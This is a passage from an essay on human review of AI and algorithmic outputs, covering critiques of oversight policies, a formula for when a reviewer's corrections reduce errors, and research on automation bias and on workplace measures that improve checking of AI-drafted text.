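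Green then looks for evidence that these elements improve decisions, and finds little. Many officials can already overrule algorithms, but they often do it badly. American judges, for example, have frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, and have tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of how an algorithm works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. He also borrows the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that organisations install automated systems because they outperform people, and then ask the same people to check them.

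Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Promising that a human will have the final say eases officials' worries about inaccuracy or unfairness without changing the algorithm. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. It relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Green replies that a tool is useful only if it changes some decisions, so it has to be good enough to do that.

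Oversight also gives managers someone to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

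Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that an agency should have to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency would first show in writing that the use is acceptable, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would do the work, and monitoring after the launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the launch. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

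The proposal reverses the burden of proof, so oversight counts as ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. It would also be slow, and a department that tests its officers on one AI system's drafts may have switched to another by the time it has the results. Green limits the full procedure to high-stakes uses, which would probably include medical advice to 6,000 households but not library opening hours.

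### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS gives a list of twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly make about human oversight. It divides them into assumptions about technology, about how people interact with it, and about how people behave. Eight of them amount to taking one of the four conditions for granted:

| Condition | What organisations wrongly assume | What happened in one case |
|---|---|---|
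| **Causal power** | Operators have the authority to decide. They also have suitable means of overriding the system. | Advisers in Polish job centres could formally change the category that an algorithm gave a job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. |
| **Epistemic access** | Operators know what to do. Automation doesn't influence their judgement, and explanations help them. The system hands unusual cases to a person. | Judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scored the risk of severe partner violence. |
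| **Self-control** | Operators are able to do the task. | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. |
| **Fitting intentions** | Operators want to reduce risk. | Australian officials issued debt notices under the Robodebt scheme without proper review, because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. |

The EDPS chose these cases as illustrations, and some fit more than one row. The Uber driver may have been unable to concentrate on a monotonous job, or she may have chosen to watch the show instead. An employer would need to know which, because a better-designed job might help with the first problem and closer supervision with the second.

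The Polish case exposes a weakness in the four conditions. When the EDPS restates them, it replaces self-control with "agency", which an operator lacks if she is too afraid of the consequences to overrule the system. This fear doesn't clearly fall under any of the conditions as Sterz and colleagues state them. An adviser who may lose her job for changing a category still has the option of changing it, though an unattractive one, and she may be alert and sincerely want to help the job seeker. Sterz and colleagues do say that an overseer must be free in her actions "in a relevant sense", and serious threats could count against that. But an organisation could check all four conditions without asking what happens to people who say no, which someone needs to ask for the sake of the press officer whose manager won't tolerate a delay.

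The other four assumptions have less to do with the reviewer. Organisations assume that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it, that humans and machines work better together, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows how the last assumption can fail. According to the EDPS, some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect, and its providers relied on doctors to catch them. Many doctors didn't have the time, tools or understanding to do so. Green's criticism applies here too, because the promise of a human check made it easier to use a system that needed repair.

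### Whether the four conditions survive

Green's evidence on overruling shows that people with causal power often make bad decisions. This is consistent with Sterz and colleagues, who never claimed that causal power was enough. Green's evidence on explanations is harder to reconcile with their account, because they list explainable systems among the things that should improve epistemic access. If explanations make people trust wrong outputs, an organisation that adds them may weaken epistemic access instead. But epistemic access is still necessary, because the officer needs to know whether the advice about filter jugs is true.

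This defence makes the account less useful. Sterz and colleagues count knowledge as sufficient if it is enough for the overseer to achieve the relevant objectives, so whenever an officer misses an error, they can say afterwards that he lacked epistemic access or self-control. No failure could then count against the account, but the account wouldn't help a department predict failures either. To make it useful, someone has to check the conditions before a disaster happens, for example by giving officers drafts with known errors and seeing what they do. This would be a small version of the experiments that Green demands. The department could use the four conditions to decide what to check, but under Green's burden of proof it would have to show that they are met rather than assume it.

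Sterz and colleagues reply to critics such as Green that the evidence is mixed, and that it would be wrong to dismiss oversight before clarifying what it is. They point to studies in which people caught a system's errors. Green himself cites one, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of an algorithm's mistakes. But he describes such results as exceptions, and one success with trained staff and one tool can't support a general presumption that oversight works.

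His objection has less force for published text than for predictions about people. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, so she has to weigh her own uncertain judgement against the algorithm's. The officer, though, can ring the helpline number, compare the streets with the engineers' map and ask a doctor about filter jugs. He can do this without being better than the AI system at writing notices. Green's reply to the Wisconsin court doesn't carry over either, because a drafting system can save time without improving anyone's decisions. Omissions are harder to catch. If the draft leaves out advice for people on home dialysis, the officer has no sentence to check, and he may not think of them. Finding out how often reviewers catch errors in practice takes experiments.

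The four conditions don't address Green's claim that oversight gives cover to bad systems. A department can use them to judge whether its officer is fit to check a draft, but not whether it should be using the drafting system. Suppose one draft in five contains invented medical advice and the officer catches nearly all of it. His success gives the department a reason to keep the system, and residents bear the risk of the errors he misses. Green would have the department improve the system or stop using it. He adds that even perfect oversight couldn't justify a system that violates people's rights. Few drafting systems do that, so for most public notices the stronger objection is that a reviewer who catches most errors can make a bad system seem acceptable.

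### Open questions

Langer and colleagues leave several problems unsolved. Their working group on law concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine when oversight is sufficient, because any threshold involves a value judgement. Somebody has to decide how many wrong notices are tolerable, and the officer's employer isn't a neutral judge of that. The group on evaluation suggested several measurements, including how a system performs with and without oversight, which would help answer Green's argument.

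It is also sometimes unclear who the overseer is. One speaker asked how people could oversee AI agents, and what should happen when no organisation deploys the system, as with a smart toy. For mental health chatbots, whose users are patients rather than overseers, participants suggested that staff in a control room might monitor the conversations and step in. Langer and colleagues allow several people to share oversight, but don't explain how the four conditions apply to a team. If one officer understands the notice and another has the power to stop it, the department needs a reliable way for the first to reach the second before six o'clock.

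Another working group asked what a "safe state" would be for a system that doesn't operate in real time. A self-driving car can often pull over, but the health department has no equivalent, because holding the notice leaves 6,000 households drinking contaminated water. The officer therefore needs to be able not only to stop the notice, but also to remove the sentence about filter jugs and send the rest.

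## How errors get past a reviewer

Suppose the pump company's press office produces 1,000 AI-drafted texts a year, and 50 contain an error. If a reviewer finds and corrects half of the faulty texts, 25 remain. But she also introduces errors into correct texts. In one release, she takes "kilowatt-hours" for a clumsy way of writing "kilowatts" and shortens it, which makes the energy figure wrong. If she introduces errors into 1% of the 950 correct texts, she adds nine or ten faulty ones, and the company publishes about 35 faulty texts instead of 50.

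The general formula needs three quantities. The share of outputs that are faulty before review is *e*. The reviewer's *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of faulty outputs that she finds and corrects. Her *false correction rate*, *f*, is the share of sound outputs that she makes wrong by changing them. After review, the share of faulty outputs is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e*(1 − *d*) stands for the errors she misses and (1 − *e*)*f* for the errors she introduces. Review makes faulty outputs rarer only if *e*·*d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*, which is the same as saying that *e* must be greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). For a reviewer with a detection rate of 0.5 and a false correction rate of 0.01, the break-even point is 0.01/0.51, or just under 2%. She cuts a 5% error rate to 3.45%, but she raises a 1% error rate to 1.49%. So the same person can improve the output of a poor drafting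 system and worsen the output of a good one.

| Faulty before review | Faulty after review, if she corrects 50% of faulty outputs | Faulty after review, if she corrects 30% of faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| 5% | 3.45% | 4.45% |
| 2% | 1.98% | 2.38% |
| 1% | 1.49% | 1.69% |

(The table assumes that she spoils 1% of sound outputs.)

Whether the error rate of real AI output is above or below the break-even point depends on what counts as one output. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 AI summaries of news articles, with a language model as the judge. In the average summary, 2.5% of sentences contradicted the original article, and another 14.7% could not be confirmed or refuted from it. An error rate of 2.5% is close to the break-even point in the example. But a press officer approves whole texts,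 and if 2.5% of sentences were wrong independently of each other, about 40% of twenty-sentence texts would contain at least one wrong sentence.

The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, as *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found when it tested AI tools on reporting tasks. It counted whole responses and found hallucinations (statements the source documents didn't support) in 4 of 10 from Gemini, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM. The samples are tiny and the tools have changed since, but all three rates are so far above 2% that even a mediocre reviewer would probably do more good than harm. A reviewer is more likely to make things worse when the outputs are short and simple, such as a chatbot's reply about opening hours.

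### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every error the same weight. If the health department's officer deletes the advice about filter jugs but misspells a street name in the same notice, the notice is still faulty, although residents are much safer. If the average error the reviewer removes would have done ten times as much harm as the average error she adds, the break-even point falls from about 2% to 0.2%. It rises if she mostly fixes product names and occasionally introduces an error into a number that someone will rely on.

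A check can also serve purposes other than accuracy. The company may want someone to hold responsible, or to slow the process down, which is one of the roles Crootof and colleagues list. It could reasonably keep a reviewer for these reasons even if she raised the error rate from 1% to 1.49%, but it couldn't then claim that she was there to make the texts more accurate.

A more serious limitation is that the formula treats *e*, *d* and *f* as independent. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may become worse at finding one, so her detection rate can fall just because the drafting system has improved.

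### Rare errors

The evidence for this comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture, as an airport screener looks for a knife in a suitcase. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how often a target was present. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the pictures and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In the formula's terms, the detection rate fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

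*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that others have since found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers. The effect can be much larger when a target is extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

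One early explanation was that after many pictures without a target, people expect not to find one and become readier to answer "nothing there". If reviewers do the same, a lower detection rate will often come with a lower false correction rate, because someone who expects no errors changes very little. The reverse also holds. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried several ways to make people find more rare targets, and the only one that worked also produced more false alarms. In a text, however, a false alarm does no damage unless the reviewer makes a change because of it. A reviewer who wrongly suspects the sales figure, looks it up and leaves it alone has lost only time.

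Reviewers may also miss rare errors because their minds wander, as *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests. In the study, 60 people looked for a letter T among letter Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After one in four displays, participants said whether they had just been thinking about something else. People missed the rare T more often, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. This finding relies on people's own reports of mind wandering. But if the explanation is right, a press officer who misses an error after forty flawless releases does so because she isn't really reading, and reminding her that AI makes mistakes may not change that.

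Humans are also poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues observe, but this matters more for some kinds of oversight than for others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in classic vigilance experiments had to notice brief signals, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An officer whose attention drifts while reviewing a press release can likewise reread the paragraph, but an employee watching a chatbot's conversations live doesn't have that chance.

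None of these experiments involved reading for meaning. A made-up study doesn't look different from a real one the way a T looks different from an L, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text. Boredom and low expectations could plausibly affect readers too. If they cut the press officer's detection rate from 0.5 to 0.3, her break-even point would rise from 2% to just over 3%.

### Deferring to the draft

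Even an attentive reviewer may accept a wrong sentence because a machine wrote it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the effects of automation bias into commission errors and omission errors. A press officer makes a commission error if she knows that the company closed its Polish factory last year but leaves it in the draft's list of current sites. She makes an omission error if the draft leaves out a product recall and she doesn't add it because nothing on the page prompts her to.

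Omissions may be a larger problem than hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, which found a 1.47% hallucination rate and a 3.45% omission rate. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used AI summaries of patients' records also reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. They could report only the omissions they noticed, so there may have been more.

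A wrong suggestion can sharply reduce a reviewer's accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, getting more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. A radiologist can't check a suggestion with a phone call, as the press officer often can.

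But the officer may not make the call if it takes too long. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to corroborate. If that holds for press releases, she will probably check the spelling of a name but accept the sales figure without checking it, although the figure matters more.

The order in which people see things also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Anyone reviewing a draft is normally in this position. The press officer has already read that sales rose by 12% when she opens the accounts, so she looks for a 12 instead of working out what the figure should be.

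Good prose may make errors harder to notice, because many people rely on bad writing as a warning sign. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had encountered hallucinations, and more than half of these said they recognised them mainly by poor content quality. The survey covered only hallucinations that participants had caught, so it can't show how many well-written ones they had missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but adds that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

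The evidence about explanations is better. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people use AI answers that may be wrong. Like Green, they report that explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also report that people tend to rely less on wrong answers when sources are cited. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. A reference helps a press officer check an answer only if she opens it, and an invented reference may reassure her if she doesn't.

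Time pressure very likely makes reviewers catch fewer errors too, but the evidence is less direct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing, because the work just had to get done. Others said they checked less when the stakes seemed low or the tool had done well so far. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting output quickly. A press officer with ten minutes might notice an odd reference and decide she has no time to follow it up.

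### Where programmers' checks failed

Dissanayake and colleagues studied how people check a language model's work. They used computer code so that they could establish exactly what was wrong and whether the participant had fixed it. The results come from 36 people who knew at least basic Python, each of whom had six tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it was wrong and visibly failed an automated check. In the last two, it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

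In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants readily identified the visible failures. They fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, a detection rate of 39%. This wasn't because they did nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least some checking beyond the compulsory test. The researchers traced what happened next:

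- In 23 cases, the checking was generic, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 40 cases, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that revealed the defect.
- In 30 of those 35 cases they understood what the evidence meant, and in 26 they also repaired the code. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

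So participants most often went wrong in choosing what to check. The press officer makes the same mistake if she reads the release three times and never opens the accounts. She has been diligent, and a record of her activity would look good, but she can't find out that the sales figure is wrong by rereading the release.

Participants were also poor judges of their own success. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. A manager therefore learns little when a reviewer says she is confident, and perhaps a little more when she says she checked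 this text less carefully than usual.

Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this pattern holds for writing, a press office should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject rather than their knowledge of chatbots.

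Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They set their own pace, and those who found a defect then had to spend time repairing it, so the difference doesn't show that more time leads to better checking. Still, the result should worry an employer who allows six minutes for each check.

### Physicians and journalists

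Several researchers have tested how physicians handle AI errors. Physicians have more training than most reviewers of AI text and more to lose from a mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group saw error-free suggestions, while the other saw suggestions in which the researchers had deliberately inserted clinically important errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse.

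The trial shows that bad AI advice can mislead physicians even after they take a course on AI. The course may still have helped, since every physician in the trial took it and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also compared physicians who received bad advice with physicians who received good advice, so part of the gap may reflect how much good advice helps rather than how much bad advice harms.

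A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The residents with more training were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the paper acknowledges that this estimate is very uncertain with so few participants. Programmers and Dratsch's radiologists showed the same pattern, and all three results suggest that knowledge of the subject helps people resist a wrong suggestion.

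*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) comes closest to testing professional communicators. In it, professional journalists used AI to turn articles into scripts for short news videos. Nobody planted errors in the AI's output. An editor later found six major and eight minor errors in the results. The AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. One script had a character offer to come and start "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

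This study involved only two professionals and six scripts, and it can't give a detection rate because its count leaves out errors that a journalist removed before filming. Many of the faults were also matters of craft, such as empty dialogue or too few facts, rather than false statements. The railings are still instructive, because the journalist noticed the phrase and could have looked it up in a minute, but assumed that the AI knew something he or she didn't.

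### What newer work adds to Vaccaro and colleagues

These findings fit an older and much broader result from Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

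This doesn't mean that a human check usually makes AI output worse, because in some of the experiments the person alone did better than the AI, so a combination could do worse than the person and still better than the AI. The pattern fits the formula. Someone who is better than the AI at a task can more easily tell its good output from its bad, so she has a high detection rate and a low false correction rate, while someone who is worse will miss errors and overrule correct answers.

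Many of the pooled experiments predate current language models, and their participants often chose between a few fixed answers. A press officer has to read a page of prose and decide which claims need checking. Newer studies are closer to this task. In one that Blanchard and colleagues review, members of the public used language models to identify medical conditions. The models could often identify the condition on their own, but people who had to ask them questions and interpret the answers did much worse, and no better than people who used their usual sources.

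Newer work also examines where a check fails. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They find that nearly all experiments measure reliance, and few measure scepticism or verification directly. If a participant accepts a false answer, an experiment that measures only reliance can't show whether she never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked badly. An employer would need to respond differently to each of these failures. The programming experiment is valuable because it recorded the intermediate steps.

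### Errors that reviewers do catch

People can catch errors in fluent text, especially when they have something to compare it with. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and identified 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. One summary stated that a doctor had decided to increase a diabetes medicine because the patient's condition was getting worse. The rater checked the full record and found that the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and that the relevant blood test had not yet been done. The summary's explanation was medically plausible, and only the record showed that it was false. Nobody knows how many errors the raters missed, so the study can't yield a detection rate.

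Experience outside the laboratory is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that physicians wrote with and without a chatbot's help, and a statistical classifier could hardly tell them apart. The physicians apparently didn't just copy the chatbot's text. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots made little use of AI-drafted replies to patients, and edited nearly all the drafts before sending them. But these results don't show which errors the clinicians found.

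### From the laboratory to the press office

A press office would not necessarily detect errors at the programmers' rate of 39%. Even within the experiment, the rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. It also rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant said that after learning of a failure, they thought there might be "a trap in the questions".

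Press officers have some advantages over these participants. They often know the subject and the people quoted, and their employer's name is on the release. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more on serious ones. An officer who expects journalists to call about the sales figure has more reason to get it right.

But errors were far more common in the experiment than they are likely to be in a good drafting system's output. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, and two of those four defects were obvious, which may have kept participants alert. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it is roughly right, a press officer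 who last saw an AI mistake three weeks ago will be much less watchful than the participants were.

Experimenters also tend to plant errors that are clearly wrong, so that they can score the answers. Errors in reporting work are often less clear-cut. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found some fabricated quotations and a wrongly expanded acronym, but almost none of the hallucinations it found fitted the specific categories researchers had developed for them. A summary that turns a source's cautious suggestion into a firm conclusion contains no invented name or number to look up, so a reviewer has to know the source well enough to notice the change.

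Errors also get through outside the laboratory. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched four large collections of scientific literature for references that matched no known publication. Typing errors and database gaps produced such references before language models existed, so the study used the earlier rate as a baseline and treated the later excess as a sign of hallucination. The excess references entered the scientific record even though each paper had at least one author who could have looked them up, as Buscaglia could have looked up the books in the Sun-Times reading list.

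The study can't show what share of invented references scientists caught, since the ones they caught never appeared in print. Newsrooms and press offices have the same gap, because they hear about only some of the errors they publish and seldom count those they stop. A press officer's detection rate may also differ so much between kinds of error that a single figure would mislead her employer. She might correct almost every misspelled product name and almost no invented studies, and her average would still look excellent if misspellings were much more common.

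## Which changes to the work make checking better

An employer that wants to publish fewer errors can make the press officer explain her approvals, change the order in which she sees material, train her differently, or have another person or an AI system check her work. Researchers have tested most of these changes, though usually on students and rarely on people who check prose.

### Making reviewers explain themselves

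What reviewers are accountable for affects how carefully they check. A press officer who expects her director to ask where a sales figure came from has a reason to open the accounts instead of trusting the draft. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this idea in a flight simulation with an imperfect automated aid, making participants accountable for different things. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that automation bias in that study fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. If the director only asks why releases are late, the press officer has a reason to check less.

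*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. In the study, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

Professional pilots responded less to imposed accountability, which had no significant effect in the simulated flights that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation bias*. But pilots who felt accountable, whether or not accountability had been imposed on them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students. Perhaps conscientious people both feel accountable and check more. If so, a director can't increase checking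 just by announcing that someone is accountable.

The sense of owning a decision may also fade as AI does more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people each read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. Average ratings of ownership of the decision fell from 5.7 out of 7 with the least AI involvement to 3.9 with the most, and readers also held the human less responsible. The participants were reacting to a story, and the study did not observe anyone at work.

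Kupfer and colleagues ran the closest test with a modern AI tool. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that overrated two applicants and underrated one in each task. They told one group that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. This group felt more responsible than the control group but did not check more or make better choices.

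The set-up may partly explain the null result. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt accountable too. The task was also easy, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) also found little benefit in two judgement experiments where participants had to justify their answers on randomly selected trials. This made participants less confident in their answers but no more accurate.

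### Conformity and defensiveness

Accountability can change what people say without improving how they think. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability encourages self-criticism mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people who must answer for something they can't undo put most of their effort into reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong.

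A press officer checking an AI-drafted press release is more likely to check it properly if the director tells her, before she opens the draft, that she will have to show how she confirmed each figure. If the director doesn't ask about the sales figure until the next morning, she will look for ways to defend it. And if the manager has already said that the release will go out at four, she knows he wants her to approve it.

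The department a corporate writer answers to can also affect what she checks. *Do the Right Thing* describes this effect in an advertising agency. Supervisors in its research department are likely to favour numbers and analysis, while those in its creative department are likely to favour empathy and personal judgement. Managers who have to justify their decisions may lean towards what their own department respects. A writer who answers only to a creative director may therefore spend her checking time on tone.

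Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, argue that accountability only changes the mix of errors unless it improves people's ability or information. They were writing about intelligence analysts, but the same could easily happen with a frightened press officer. If she deletes every figure she can't confirm within ten minutes, she will remove more false figures but also more true ones.

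Tetlock and Mellers compare judging people by their methods with judging them by their results. A press officer judged only by her method can fill in a checklist without opening the accounts. If she is judged only by published errors, she is blamed for some she could not have found, and may hide others. Tetlock and Mellers recommend experimenting with mixtures of the two. For example, the director could ask how she checked a release and also count the errors readers report.

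### When only changes need a reason

Some rules require reviewers to justify a decision only when they overrule the AI system. Under such a rule, a press officer can approve a doubtful figure with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it. Suppose she would spend up to ten minutes to stop an error she was certain of, and the paragraph takes seven minutes to write. Objecting is then worthwhile for her only if she is at least 70% sure the figure is wrong. She will approve a figure she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong, and the records won't show her doubt.

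This argument rests on incentives, not an experiment, and a duty to give reasons for overruling advice can be useful where people wrongly overrule good advice. The judges Green describes, who often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release, might have done so less if required to give reasons. For a drafting system that invents studies, asking for a short reason, such as "matches the March accounts", is safer if reviewers must give one whether they accept or reject the output. This adds time to every approval, and the reasons may soon become formulaic.

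### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Working out what a draft should say before reading it helps checkers avoid deferring to it and, unlike most remedies, also helps them catch omissions. The press officer could calculate the sales growth from the accounts before she opens the draft, so that she isn't just looking for the draft's figure. The health department's officer could first list what a boil-water notice must contain, including advice for people on home dialysis.

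Showing people AI advice straight away can artificially raise over-reliance, so *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had participants answer each question themselves before seeing advice from GPT-4o, a language model.

Hiding the AI's answer also removes its help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw an AI model's suggestions with people who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. Of those who saw the suggestions, 61% adopted the model's suggestion even when it was wrong. Those who didn't see them showed no such over-reliance, but they were 25 percentage points less accurate when the model was right and not significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

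A press officer who worked out everything before reading the AI's draft would end up writing most of the release herself. She can save much of that time by working out only the two or three facts that would do the most harm if wrong or missing.

### Forced pauses

Designers can also build in an obstacle, called a *cognitive forcing function*, that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried three versions, in which participants had to ask for the AI's advice, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an employer that introduces them should expect complaints and attempts to get around them.

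Newer tests involve language models. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people review AI-generated plans and drafts for writing projects, some of which contained errors. The researchers counted the errors people missed and the sound drafts they wrongly rejected. People using the version of the interface that dealt with assumptions were somewhat more accurate, though not uniformly, and some of the differences in over-reliance between versions weren't statistically significant.

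*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an AI assistant that gave reasons against its own recommendation when users' trust was high, and reasons for it when their trust was low. Over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% among high-trust users, and under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% among low-trust users. A press office that wanted to copy this would need to know how much its reviewers trusted the system at any moment, which might mean repeatedly interrupting them to ask.

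A pause gives the press officer time but no guidance on what to check, which is where the programmers most often went wrong. If the "approve" button is greyed out for thirty seconds, she may just read the release a third time. A question such as "Which document does this figure come from?" at least points her to the accounts.

### Checking claim by claim

Checking claims one at a time leaves the checker little choice about what to check. The press officer marks every name, number, quotation and reference in the draft, opens the original source for each, and records where she found it. She can no longer accept the university study just because it sounds plausible, since she would have no source to record.

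Reviewers may check AI output better if they see the source without the AI's opinion of it, but the evidence is indirect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared people who rated AI output without help with people who had various kinds of AI assistance. When the assisting AI was wrong, seeing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together more than halved the odds of a correct rating. Raters who had assistance without a verdict did not do significantly worse than those without help, which gives some support for withholding the AI's opinion. But raters who saw only the verdict didn't do significantly worse either, and accuracy was at least slightly lower with every kind of assistance, so the experiment doesn't settle which part of the assistance lowered accuracy.

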